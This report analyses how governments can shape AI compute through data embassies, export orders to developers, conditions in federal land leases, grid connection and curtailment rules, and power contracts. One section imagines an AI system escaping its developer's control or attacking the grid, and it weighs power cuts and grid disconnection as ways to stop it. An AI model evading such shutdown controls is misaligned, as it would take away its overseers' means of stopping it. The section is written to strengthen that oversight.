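Some host states voluntarily give up part of their territorial authority by agreeing to a data embassy, in which another state's law applies to a data center on the host's soil or to the data inside. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy treaty in June 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records, such as its population and land registers, in a government data center in Luxembourg so that they can survive a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's permission. The two countries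 wrote a separate agreement because the existing treaty on diplomatic relations did not clearly cover a server room away from the embassy. Monaco reached a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

Bahrain extended the idea to private customers. Its Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 lets the law of a foreign customer's home country govern data the customer keeps in a Bahraini data center, provided Bahrain has recognized that country for the purpose. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a similar draft law for AI, the Global AI Hub Law, for comment. It describes three kinds of site. A "private hub" would serve only a foreign government, under that government's law. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia could host customers' data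 under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

These arrangements appeal to countries trying to attract foreign AI companies because they reassure customers who distrust the host's courts or police. But a host that has promised never to search a building can still cut off its electricity, although doing so would probably break the agreement.

Nobody has yet shown how AI safety rules would work in a data embassy. The host country would give up its right to inspect the training, and the foreign state would have that right but no inspectors nearby. If the foreign state had no rules on training abroad, the site could have less oversight than an ordinary data center in either country.

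### Withdrawing a model without touching a data center

A government can also give orders directly to an AI developer, without going through the data center or its operator. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

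The Commerce Department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing a Reuters report on the letter, says the department expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

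Late the same day, Anthropic shut off all access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too, presumably because the company had no quick way to check every user's nationality. On June 30, after a review with Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

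The US government cut off access to two models worldwide within hours and kept it off for almost three weeks. No utility cut power, and the data centers could keep running other models on the same chips. A county that wanted to stop Fable 5 would first have had to find out where it was running, and shutting down one site would have left copies running at others.

The method has legal and practical limits. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* was written before the government had made the order public, so it had to rely on Anthropic's description, and outsiders could not easily check the order's legal basis. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and had kept the models' files to itself, giving customers access only over the internet. If Anthropic had published the files, the order could not have recalled the copies. The power also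 belongs to the developer's home government. Customers in Germany lost access to both models along with everyone else, regardless of how many suitable chips were in Germany.

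## Can a government attach AI safety conditions to land?

The US government owns large tracts of land with power lines, water and fiber, some of them once part of the nuclear weapons program. A company that wants to build there needs a lease, and the government can write terms into it that no zoning board could impose. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed an order that would have used leases to set conditions on AI models as well as on buildings. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later.

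### What the Biden order would have required

Executive Order 14141, which the Federal Register published as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each. They would lease the land for "frontier" AI data centers, meaning ones able to train a model that roughly matches the best of its time. The companies would own the buildings. Section 4(h) listed the lease terms, of which these matter most here:

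| Subject | What the company would have to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which also cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Federal agencies still had to choose the standards |
| Evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to support research and testing on models trained, changed, run or stored at the site | No test result would automatically stop a model |
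| Investors | Report who finances the site and the models in it, and limit the role of anyone the departments object to on national security grounds | The departments decided case by case |
| Government use | Give the government access to models for national security work, at market rates or better | Procurement law still applied |
| Spare compute | Plan to offer capacity not needed for frontier training to startups and small firms | No minimum amount |
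| Power | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | Gas counted if the plant captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide |

The departments had to include a term only as far as the law allowed and national security or the public interest supported it, which gave them a lot of discretion. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have examined models for national security and "other significant risks", but the order gave it no power to halt a training run or block a release. The requirements for protecting computing hardware were stronger. The Defense Department was to write rules, with penalties, for the hardware at its sites, and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules at its own.

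The power term was stricter than the standard many companies apply, which counts their electricity as clean if they buy as much clean power over a year as they use. The order required new clean sources to cover demand in every hour and be able to deliver to the site. A solar farm that averaged 100 MW over the year would match the annual use of a 100 MW data center at full load, but without batteries it would leave the data center short of power every night. The spare compute term was milder, since small firms would have paid for what they used.

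To win a site, applicants would also have had to describe the frontier training they planned. The departments would have known what a company wanted to train before it started building, which counties and utilities rarely know.

### Speed in return for conditions

Companies had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission and eventual demolition. In return, the government would help reduce delays. Federal agencies were to assign staff to the environmental reviews and aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. The Energy Department would identify underused connection points on the grid and work with transmission companies to get the sites connected by the end of 2027. It could also buy transformers in advance and resell them, to encourage manufacturers to expand.

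In January 2025, no federal statute required AI developers to let the government test their models. Biden could still require it of companies that leased federal land, because the government, as owner, could set the lease terms. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the Energy Department lease its property, and another statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets the military lease land on terms that promote national defense or the public interest. A lease binds only the company that signs it, but that company can agree to a wide range of terms. If a tenant refused to have its models tested, the government could treat the refusal as a breach of contract and perhaps end the lease, without proving that the tenant had broken any AI law. Agencies must still follow the leasing statutes, and no court has ruled on whether those statutes allow them to require model testing.

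### The reversal

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), issued on July 23, revoked Biden's order. The new order offers federal land for data centers that need more than 100 MW, and possibly loans, grants and tax incentives. It contains no terms on model weights, evaluations, investors, spare compute or clean power. On military land, the Secretary of Defense is to lease space competitively, "subject to security and force protection considerations." Those considerations concern the safety of the base and its troops, and do not cover the AI models a tenant trains.

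Biden's timetable called for solicitations by March 31, 2025, and winners by June 30. Instead, the Department of Energy asked for comments on 16 possible sites in April. It issued its first solicitation on September 9, according to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide for developers by the law firm Perkins Coie. By then the old terms no longer applied, so no developer ever had to decide whether to accept them at an Energy Department site, and there is no direct evidence of what companies would have agreed to.

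### Who is building on federal land?

The day after Trump's order, the department named four sites, all with a nuclear history. It later chose developers for two of them. At Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will build and run the campus and NextEra Energy will supply the power, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At Savannah River, South Carolina, the government contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department turned down proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the time being to concentrate on other sites, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

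| Site | Land for development | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres | Selections due by December 19, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | about 245 acres | Proposals turned down for now (August 2026) |
| Paducah | about 785 acres | Brookfield and NextEra chosen; 1.8 GW campus (July 2026) |
| Savannah River | 250–450 acres | Amentum negotiating a lease; 1 GW data center (July 2026) |

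Both chosen projects will start with natural gas. Paducah is to have 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Savannah River would later move to nuclear power. Neither project's gas plants would have met Biden's condition on power without carbon capture.

The biggest project is at a fifth site, a former uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. OpenAI intends to lease most of the campus (Forster, 2026), which is planned at 10 GW (Deutscher, 2026). The lease is for 20 years, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. Some of the land may be private, since the campus covers several thousand acres "at and around" the old plant (Pike County, 2026). The county published proposed terms for the project in November. It wants $1.5 billion in payments if the developer completes all 17 buildings, in exchange for a 15-year exemption from property tax.

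### What the new leases can require

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for Oak Ridge, shows how much power a federal landlord keeps even without Biden's terms. A bidder must be an American company with majority American ownership. The department reviews the bidder for foreign influence before the award and throughout the lease, and the company cannot appeal the result. The company must report any change in its foreign ties within 15 business days. The department can demand that a person or firm leave the project, and can end the lease if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

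These rules keep much of the substance of Biden's investor term. The terms on ownership, entry and use of the property do not mention model weights or evaluations, but the department says its list of requirements is incomplete, and it could add others in the final lease.

An administration could use three of the lease's ordinary property terms for AI policy. The tenant may use the land only for purposes the lease expressly permits, so the lease could name the kinds of AI work allowed. The tenant needs written approval for every sublease, so the department could refuse an AI company that would not accept testing. The government may also add requirements to bring the lease into line with the department's policies, which the department can change. Lawyers would surely argue over how broadly each term applies, particularly if the department tried to use it after a company had spent billions of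 dollars on a building.

### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress has suggested faster grid connections for data centers that accept security controls. It has also proposed "special compute zones", where the government would remove obstacles to building large AI data centers and the companies that built there would accept stronger security in return.

A deal that gives developers speed in return for security is easier to agree on than Biden's long list of conditions, because developers already want to stop competitors and foreign spies from stealing their models. But protection against theft doesn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model or a paying customer from misusing one. Addressing those risks would require a separate term on evaluations, which developers have less reason to want.

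Timing also makes the conditions harder to enforce. A company gets its permits at the start but pays for security every year. Once the data center is running, the government has already given the company what it promised. On federal land, it can still use the lease to enforce the conditions. If a zone included private land, the government would need another way to enforce them there, such as a connection agreement that lapses when the company stops complying.

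### Was private land good enough?

A company will accept safety conditions only if the federal site is still at least as good for it as its best private site. Land is a tiny part of a data center's cost, so the federal site has to open sooner or offer more power.

Biden's timetable allowed 30 months from the choice of winners to full operation at the end of 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US average at 24 months from approval to first operation. The two periods are not directly comparable, because a large campus reaches full capacity well after its first building opens, but they are not evidence that federal land would have saved developers a year.

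Federal land also brings delays. Because leasing it is a federal decision, the National Environmental Policy Act requires the agency to consider the environmental effects of a lease first. A private site that needs no federal approval can avoid that review. Old nuclear sites may need cleanup, and Perkins Coie warned that these requirements could disrupt tight construction schedules. At Paducah, the department asked for offers in November 2025 and expects construction to finish in 2031.

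But federal land has become more attractive to developers since Biden's order. The former uranium plants have transmission lines that would take years to build elsewhere, and local opposition has made private sites riskier. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists overcoming that opposition among the administration's aims. One of the two Oak Ridge tracts is exempt from local zoning. OpenAI's plans for Portsmouth suggest that a leading developer will build on such a site if it offers enough power. The government may therefore have dropped its conditions just as its land was becoming valuable enough for developers to accept some of them.

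The government probably could not have kept all of its conditions. Requiring hourly clean power might have meant waiting years for a reactor, while an agreement on testing would mostly have required staff time. The government would have had a much better chance of keeping its conditions if the lease had covered only security and evaluations.

### Does a condition follow the model?

Suppose the Paducah lease included Biden's evaluation term. An AI company rents the campus from Brookfield, trains a model there and copies it to a private data center in Texas. The government could still ask to test the copy in Texas, because the term covered models "developed" at the site as well as those running there.

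Safety conditions attached to land might bind the wrong company. Biden's order placed the testing duty on whoever owned or operated the data center, which at Paducah would be Brookfield. Brookfield could not hand over a tenant's model for testing unless the tenant had agreed. The Department of Energy could fix this by approving a sublease only if the AI company signed the evaluation agreement itself.

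If the AI company later refused a test, the department could threaten to end the lease. That threat is serious if the company needs the site, but weak if it has plenty of compute elsewhere. Ending the lease also wouldn't remove the copy in Texas. By contrast, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic affected two models everywhere they ran, because it bound the developer.

A developer could also avoid the term from the start by training its riskiest model on private land and using the federal site only for older ones.

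### Who would inspect?

The Oak Ridge terms let officials enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. But an evaluation requires both access to the model itself and people who know how to test it.

The federal government is better placed to do this than a county. Its Oak Ridge National Laboratory, next to one of the proposed sites, has more than 7,000 employees and runs Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But the government would have several interests in the same project. As landlord it wants the campus to succeed, and as a possible customer it may want the models quickly. Biden's order partly separated these roles, because the AI Safety Institute belonged to the Commerce Department while the Defense and Energy Departments held the land. However, the agreement was for "collaborative" work, and the order did not provide for surprise inspections.

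### How easily can the next president undo it?

A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and Trump revoked Biden's after 190 days. A signed lease is harder to undo because it is a contract, and revoking the order behind it does not cancel the tenant's obligations. If the Energy Department had signed leases on Biden's terms before the revocation, the tenants would still have owed the government evaluations and security measures. However, Trump's officials could have released them from those terms or never requested an evaluation.

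A government can waive its rights under a lease, but it generally can't add duties without the tenant's consent unless the lease allows it. A future president who wanted to test models at Paducah or Portsmouth would have to negotiate that with the tenant, or rely on the lease's general clauses about use, subleases and department policy. Leases signed in the next year or two without AI terms could limit what federal landlords can require into the 2040s.

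Congress could make conditions more durable by writing them into the leasing statutes, which a president cannot revoke. It could also pass laws that cover private sites, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed doing through a national moratorium.

The government could also transfer the land to developers, which would leave it with no lease to enforce, though it could write conditions into the deed. Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication, reported from a panel discussion that the Energy Department had not decided whether to lease land for data centers or transfer it. Jennifer Chandler, a council member in the village next to the Portsmouth site, preferred a transfer because the land would then become taxable.

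## How do grid rules decide who gets power, and when?

A company that builds on private land doesn't have to accept the conditions in a federal lease, but it usually still needs a grid connection. The rules for granting connections apply to every applicant in an area, so they can determine which companies get compute first, even where nobody has tried to regulate AI.

### From request to connection

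When a developer applies for a connection, the utility's engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line would overload or the voltage would drop too far, including when another line or a power plant fails. If so, they work out which upgrades would solve the problem, what these would cost and how long they would take. The developer then signs an agreement and puts up financial security, and the utility builds the upgrades.

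Utilities differ in how they study new demand. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the process at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states. Each utility in PJM uses its own method, and PJM mainly checks that the local upgrades don't harm the wider network. PJM's tariff, the document that sets its rates and terms, had no study procedure specific to large loads. FERC suggested that PJM define large loads as customers of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines, and that each study take no longer than 60 to 90 days.

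The price of a connection depends on who requests it. A customer who requests new transmission service from PJM pays for every upgrade the request makes necessary. But a data center usually buys its power from a utility that already has transmission service, and the utility only has to report the extra demand. The utility can spread the cost of local upgrades over everyone in its zone, and PJM divides half the cost of major regional lines among all its zones. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in one Virginia utility's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

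FERC's proposed remedy is an agreement in which a large customer guarantees a minimum contribution to the utility's transmission costs, as the law firm White & Case explains. Consumer advocates from five states objected that this did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### Why queues hold more demand than anyone will build

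Suppose a company wants one 300 MW site. It doesn't know which utility will offer the earliest connection date, so it applies to five. The queues then contain 1,500 MW of requests for 300 MW of real demand. Four of the utilities may plan lines for a customer who never arrives, and a serious applicant further back may get a later date as a result. Land developers without a tenant also have reason to apply, because a connection date raises a plot's price.

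These requests distort forecasts too. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. It planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity to cover a shortfall. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The 91 percent drop exaggerates how wrong the forecasts were, because the purchase covers only the gap between expected demand and supply, and a modest change in demand can close most of that gap. Even so, PJM could have bought several large power plants' worth of capacity for data centers that the utilities no longer expected.

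### Whom each rule favors

**First come, first served** is the simplest way to share out scarce capacity. It favors applicants who file early, often land developers and companies that already own sites. It also favors those who file in many places at once.

Many grid operators therefore ask for **readiness deposits** or other proof that a project is serious, such as control of its land. The amounts can be tiny by the industry's standards. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and up to $325,000 in study deposits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $550 million, so SPP's fee and deposits together equal about five hours of delay. They might deter a small speculator who files dozens of requests, but not a cloud company. FERC has suggested requirements that rise at each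 stage of the study, which would deter more speculation but also make it harder for a young company to stay in the queue.

A grid operator can also favor applicants who bring new generation. This helps companies that can order turbines years ahead or sign a long power purchase agreement. But the new plants also need grid connections, and few can get one quickly. PJM's fast track will consider at most ten requests a year for two years, each for at least 250 MW of generation that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*).

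Applicants can connect before the upgrades are finished if they **accept curtailment**, which means agreeing to use less power when the grid is short of it. SPP offers this service for up to seven years, giving customers time to arrange a permanent supply. Curtailment suits training well, because a developer can save a model's progress and pause. Inference is harder to interrupt, although a company with many data centers can send users' requests to another region. Curtailment is hardest for a landlord whose tenants all expect constant power.

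Under **official priority**, a government decides which projects matter most, as in the United Arab Emirates. British Columbia announced in October 2025 that companies would compete for a fixed amount of power, initially 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers every two years. This approach favors companies that can offer what the government wants, or that have good access to its officials.

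### Three applicants for 1 GW

Three applicants want power from a hypothetical network that can carry another 1 GW at peak times. A land developer without a tenant applies first, for 700 MW. An AI lab that needs 500 MW for training applies second. It can pay a deposit and pause its work, but it has no power plants. A cloud company applies last, for 800 MW. It can pay a deposit and build 800 MW of new generation, but its customers won't accept interruptions. If a rule leaves some capacity unallocated, the earliest remaining applicant gets it.

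| Rule | Land developer | AI lab | Cloud company | Total connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 700 MW | 300 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| Deposit the land developer can't afford | 0 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| New generation first | 200 MW | 0 | 800 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Curtailable loads admitted on top | 700 MW | 500 MW (interruptible) | 300 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Official priority for the lab | 500 MW | 500 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW |

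Depending on the rule, the lab gets anywhere from none to all of the power it requested, and only the official priority rule depends on what the lab plans to train. Curtailment connects the most demand because the lab frees network capacity at peak times. New generation could have a similar effect if the cloud company's plants were next to its data center and ran whenever the network was full, but power from distant plants would still need the same lines.

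The lab would probably be glad to accept curtailment. If the grid operator cut its power for 100 hours a year, the lab would lose 1.1 percent of its running time. A 100 MW site with new chips can earn nearly $200 million a month, so a 500 MW site would lose at most about $137 million a year. Waiting a year for a firm connection would cost the lab $2.75 billion.

### Which government makes the rules?

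The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity in the United States between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which one power company sells to another. States regulate retail sales to final customers, local distribution, and the siting of data centers and most power plants. A large data center falls under both because it is a retail customer that needs the interstate transmission network.

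On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright exercised a rarely used power by directing FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. In his draft, he claimed federal authority over connecting new loads above 20 MW to transmission lines, a process that states and utilities had mostly handled. He also suggested studying data centers together with the power plants that would serve them. The Energy Secretary can propose such rules, but FERC decides whether to adopt them.

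On January 16, 2026, the White House and governors from PJM's 13 states called for an emergency purchase of new capacity. They wanted the cost to fall on electricity suppliers serving new data centers that had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to curtailment. PJM was already working on its own plan, and the same day its board proposed that some new data centers without matching generation should accept curtailment.

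PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, went further and asked FERC to rule that PJM could refuse any large data center it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports. FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unlawful without that power.

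FERC answered Wright on June 18 with separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of a national rule. According to its announcement, FERC gave them 60 days to justify their tariffs or propose changes on five subjects, including faster studies, protection against cost shifting, and new services for flexible loads. The orders themselves changed no tariff, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had done less than the Trump administration wanted. The think tank American Action Forum saw an advantage in FERC's limited approach, arguing that orders within FERC's jurisdiction are more likely to survive a state challenge.

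FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study the transmission service that large loads need. It left states in charge of the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to a data center, and siting. It also told grid operators not to disrupt existing deals, so companies that had already secured power kept their advantage.

Under the curtailment plan PJM filed on August 13, a large data center could connect without bringing enough new capacity to cover its demand, but PJM could require it to cut the uncovered part when supplies ran dangerously low. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that these cuts would come before PJM called on existing customers who are paid to reduce their demand through its pre-emergency programs. A summary by PJM (2026) adds that data centers could switch to on-site backup power instead.

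On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, objecting that PJM was intruding on state jurisdiction and that the plan appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In June, however, FERC had complained that PJM's tariff did not require equipment for disconnecting large loads remotely to keep the network reliable. FERC probably treated the two cases differently because disconnecting a site to protect the network is part of running the transmission system, while deciding in advance which retail customers must go without power looks much more like a term of retail sale.

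FERC has not confirmed that PJM may turn away data centers it can't serve, nor has it allowed PJM to cut their power first during shortages. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the decision leaves the issue largely to the states. But shortages cross state borders, and a state that imposed strict curtailment alone might lose projects to a neighbor on the same grid.

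The grid operators filed their replies to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Studying them together could avoid grid upgrades that become unnecessary when a data center and a power plant are built close together, but the review would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind. Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. If FERC finds the replies inadequate, it can impose its own terms. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that it would, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

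### What Texas can switch off

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Wholesale sales inside it do not count as interstate commerce, so the state could decide on its own most of the questions that FERC and PJM are arguing about.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more, although the state's utility commission may lower the threshold. Based on the calculation for a 100 MW site, 75 MW would run about 15,000 of NVIDIA's current accelerators. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose their other requests for power in the state.

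The law also gives ERCOT new powers in a shortage. Large loads that connect after December 31, 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders "load shed", the rolling blackouts that keep the grid from collapsing. If a data center has enough backup generation, ERCOT can order it to run on that generation or reduce its demand before load shed becomes necessary. The law required ERCOT to set up a voluntary service that pays large customers to cut demand when ERCOT expects an emergency.

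ERCOT can order a utility to disconnect an entire new data center, but only to protect the electricity supply, and it can't choose which computers stop. Sites that connected before 2026 don't have to install the switching equipment used for disconnection, and a disconnected site can keep computing on its backup generators.

### Ireland's freeze and what replaced it

Ireland had to ration power earlier than most countries because data centers clustered around Dublin. By 2024, the country's data centers used 22 percent of its metered electricity. In November 2021, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to assess new data centers by whether the location was already constrained, whether the applicant could provide generation to match its demand, and whether it could reduce consumption when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network,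 then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers in the Dublin area until about 2028. This amounted to a freeze on new projects, but data centers with existing contracts could keep growing.

The regulator replaced these criteria with a new policy in December 2025. A large new data center must provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches the full capacity it requests and takes part in the wholesale market. The data center must also cover at least 80 percent of its annual electricity use with additional renewable power from Ireland, but it has six years to reach that level.

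A 100 MW data center at full load uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. Covering 80 percent of that with wind farms that average 30 percent of their maximum output would take about 270 MW of turbines, on top of 100 MW of backup plants or batteries. The biggest cloud companies can finance this far more easily than a small Irish firm can. The policy changes where data centers go, when they open and who can afford them, but it sets no conditions on what they compute.

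### May a regulator consider what the computing is for?

FERC must ensure that transmission rates and terms are just, reasonable and "not unduly discriminatory or preferential". It may treat customers differently if they differ in ways that matter to the grid. That is why it could approve special rules in SPP that require large loads to limit how fast their demand changes and to supply live data. A grid operator could probably distinguish training from inference on the same basis, if training made a site's demand swing more sharply. It would have much more trouble favoring medical research over chatbots that used power in the same way.

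The Supreme Court has read the law narrowly before. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Court held that the agency's duty to serve the public interest did not give it general authority to promote public welfare. The agency could act on discrimination only where the discrimination affected its tasks, for example by raising costs that customers then paid. The dangers of an AI model seem even further from those tasks. And if FERC doubts that PJM may treat data centers differently based on whether they brought new power plants, it is unlikely to let PJM treat them differently based on the models they train.

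State utility commissions usually work under similar bans on undue preference, but a legislature can change the commission's instructions. There is precedent in Canada, where British Columbia's government directed its utility regulator in December 2022 to excuse BC Hydro, the public utility, for 18 months from having to connect new cryptocurrency miners. Conifex, a timber company that had planned crypto mining sites, sued and lost in the province's Supreme Court in 2024. A government can therefore refuse power to one kind of computing if it has clear legal authority, but a utility can recognize a crypto mine much more easily than a dangerous AI training run.

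### Could a power cut stop a dangerous AI?

If a developer lost control of an AI system or refused an order to stop a training run, one advantage of remote disconnection would be that it doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation. A utility can open a switch outside the site even if the operator's own software no longer works, provided the AI can't reach the switch's controls.

Today's curtailment powers were not written to stop dangerous AI systems. Texas can cut off large loads in an electricity shortage, and FERC's June order discusses disconnection to keep the transmission system reliable. Neither would cover an AI system that was helping someone make a biological weapon while the grid worked normally. Federal law might cover an AI system that attacked the grid itself. Under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency after a cyberattack,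 and the Energy Secretary can then issue emergency orders lasting up to 15 days. These could plausibly include an order to disconnect the data center behind the attack, though nobody has tested this.

Cutting a data center's grid connection may not stop its computers, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators follow. Cutting the connection is still enough for a grid operator in a shortage, who only needs the site to stop drawing power from the network. To stop the computers in an AI emergency, officials would also have to shut down the backup supply, which normally means sending someone to the site or getting the data center's operator to do it. Losing the grid connection might barely affect a data center with its own gas plant.

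SPP normally lets a large load raise or lower its demand by at most 20 MW a minute, so a 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to power down. The grid operator can order a faster change, but a sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can disturb voltage and frequency for everyone else on the grid. It would be safer to prepare a shutdown plan for each large site in advance.

A power cut at one site also leaves copies of the model running at other sites, whereas an order to the developer, like the one Anthropic received, can cover those copies too. A power cut would make more sense as a backup if the developer couldn't or wouldn't obey such an order, particularly during training at a single huge site, before copies had spread. Even then, a legislature would first have to specify who may declare an AI emergency and require the shutdown to cover on-site power as well as grid power.

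## Do power contracts favor the largest companies?

An operator with a grid connection still has to buy the electricity, often under a contract that lasts more than a decade. Microsoft can commit to 12 years of payments without much trouble, but a two-year-old startup may first have to find a richer company to guarantee its payments. Power contracts could therefore affect who gets to build advanced AI, even though no official intended this.

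### Four ways to buy electricity

Most data centers buy power from the local utility. The biggest increasingly fall under a **large-load tariff**, a published set of prices and terms for customers above a certain size. Utility Dive reports that one tracker had counted 264 filings for such tariffs by mid-August 2026.

Companies can also sign a **power purchase agreement** directly with a producer, often for 10 to 20 years. The electricity rarely flows straight to the data center. In the common "virtual" version, the producer sells into the wholesale market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. If the agreed price is $60 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the producer $15 when the market price is $45 and receives $20 when it is $80. The steady income helps the producer borrow money for a new plant, but the data center still needs a connection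 from its utility.

A company can also buy power from **an existing plant next to its data center**. In March 2024, Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from Talen Energy, which was to supply the campus directly from the plant. Utilities objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying its share, and FERC rejected an expansion of the arrangement that November. In June 2025, Amazon and Talen agreed to switch to delivery over the grid.

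Finally, a company can **buy the power producer**. In December 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops solar farms, batteries and data center sites. The price was $4.75 billion plus debt, which very few AI companies could afford.

### What the buyer has to promise

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared 55 large-load tariffs. According to Utility Dive, the average minimum contract rose from five years in tariffs from before 2025 to 12 years in later ones. Most tariffs also require minimum payments and collateral, and exit fees are becoming more common. Utilities use these terms because if they build lines for a data center that closes after three years, their other customers may have to pay for them.

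Suppose a company wants 500 MW from Evergy, a utility in Kansas. KCLY Radio's *KCC Approves New Power Rate Plan for Large Energy Users* explains that Evergy's terms cover new sites of 75 MW or more. The customer signs for at least 12 years, pays every month for at least 80 percent of its contracted power, and provides collateral equal to two years of payments. Assume fixed charges of $20 per kilowatt a month, a round number for illustration, and collateral that only has to cover minimum bills.

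Minimum monthly bill: 500,000 kW × 80% × $20 = $8 million

Collateral: $8 million × 24 months = $192 million

Minimum payments over 12 years: $8 million × 144 months ≈ $1.15 billion

The company has to guarantee $192 million before it sells any computing. The exit fee equals the remaining minimum bills, so a company that canceled the contract at the start of the 12 years would owe the full $1.15 billion. The collateral is small for an established company. Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so $192 million is about a day and a half of its revenue. A company with no revenue has to raise the money from investors or persuade a bank to guarantee it.

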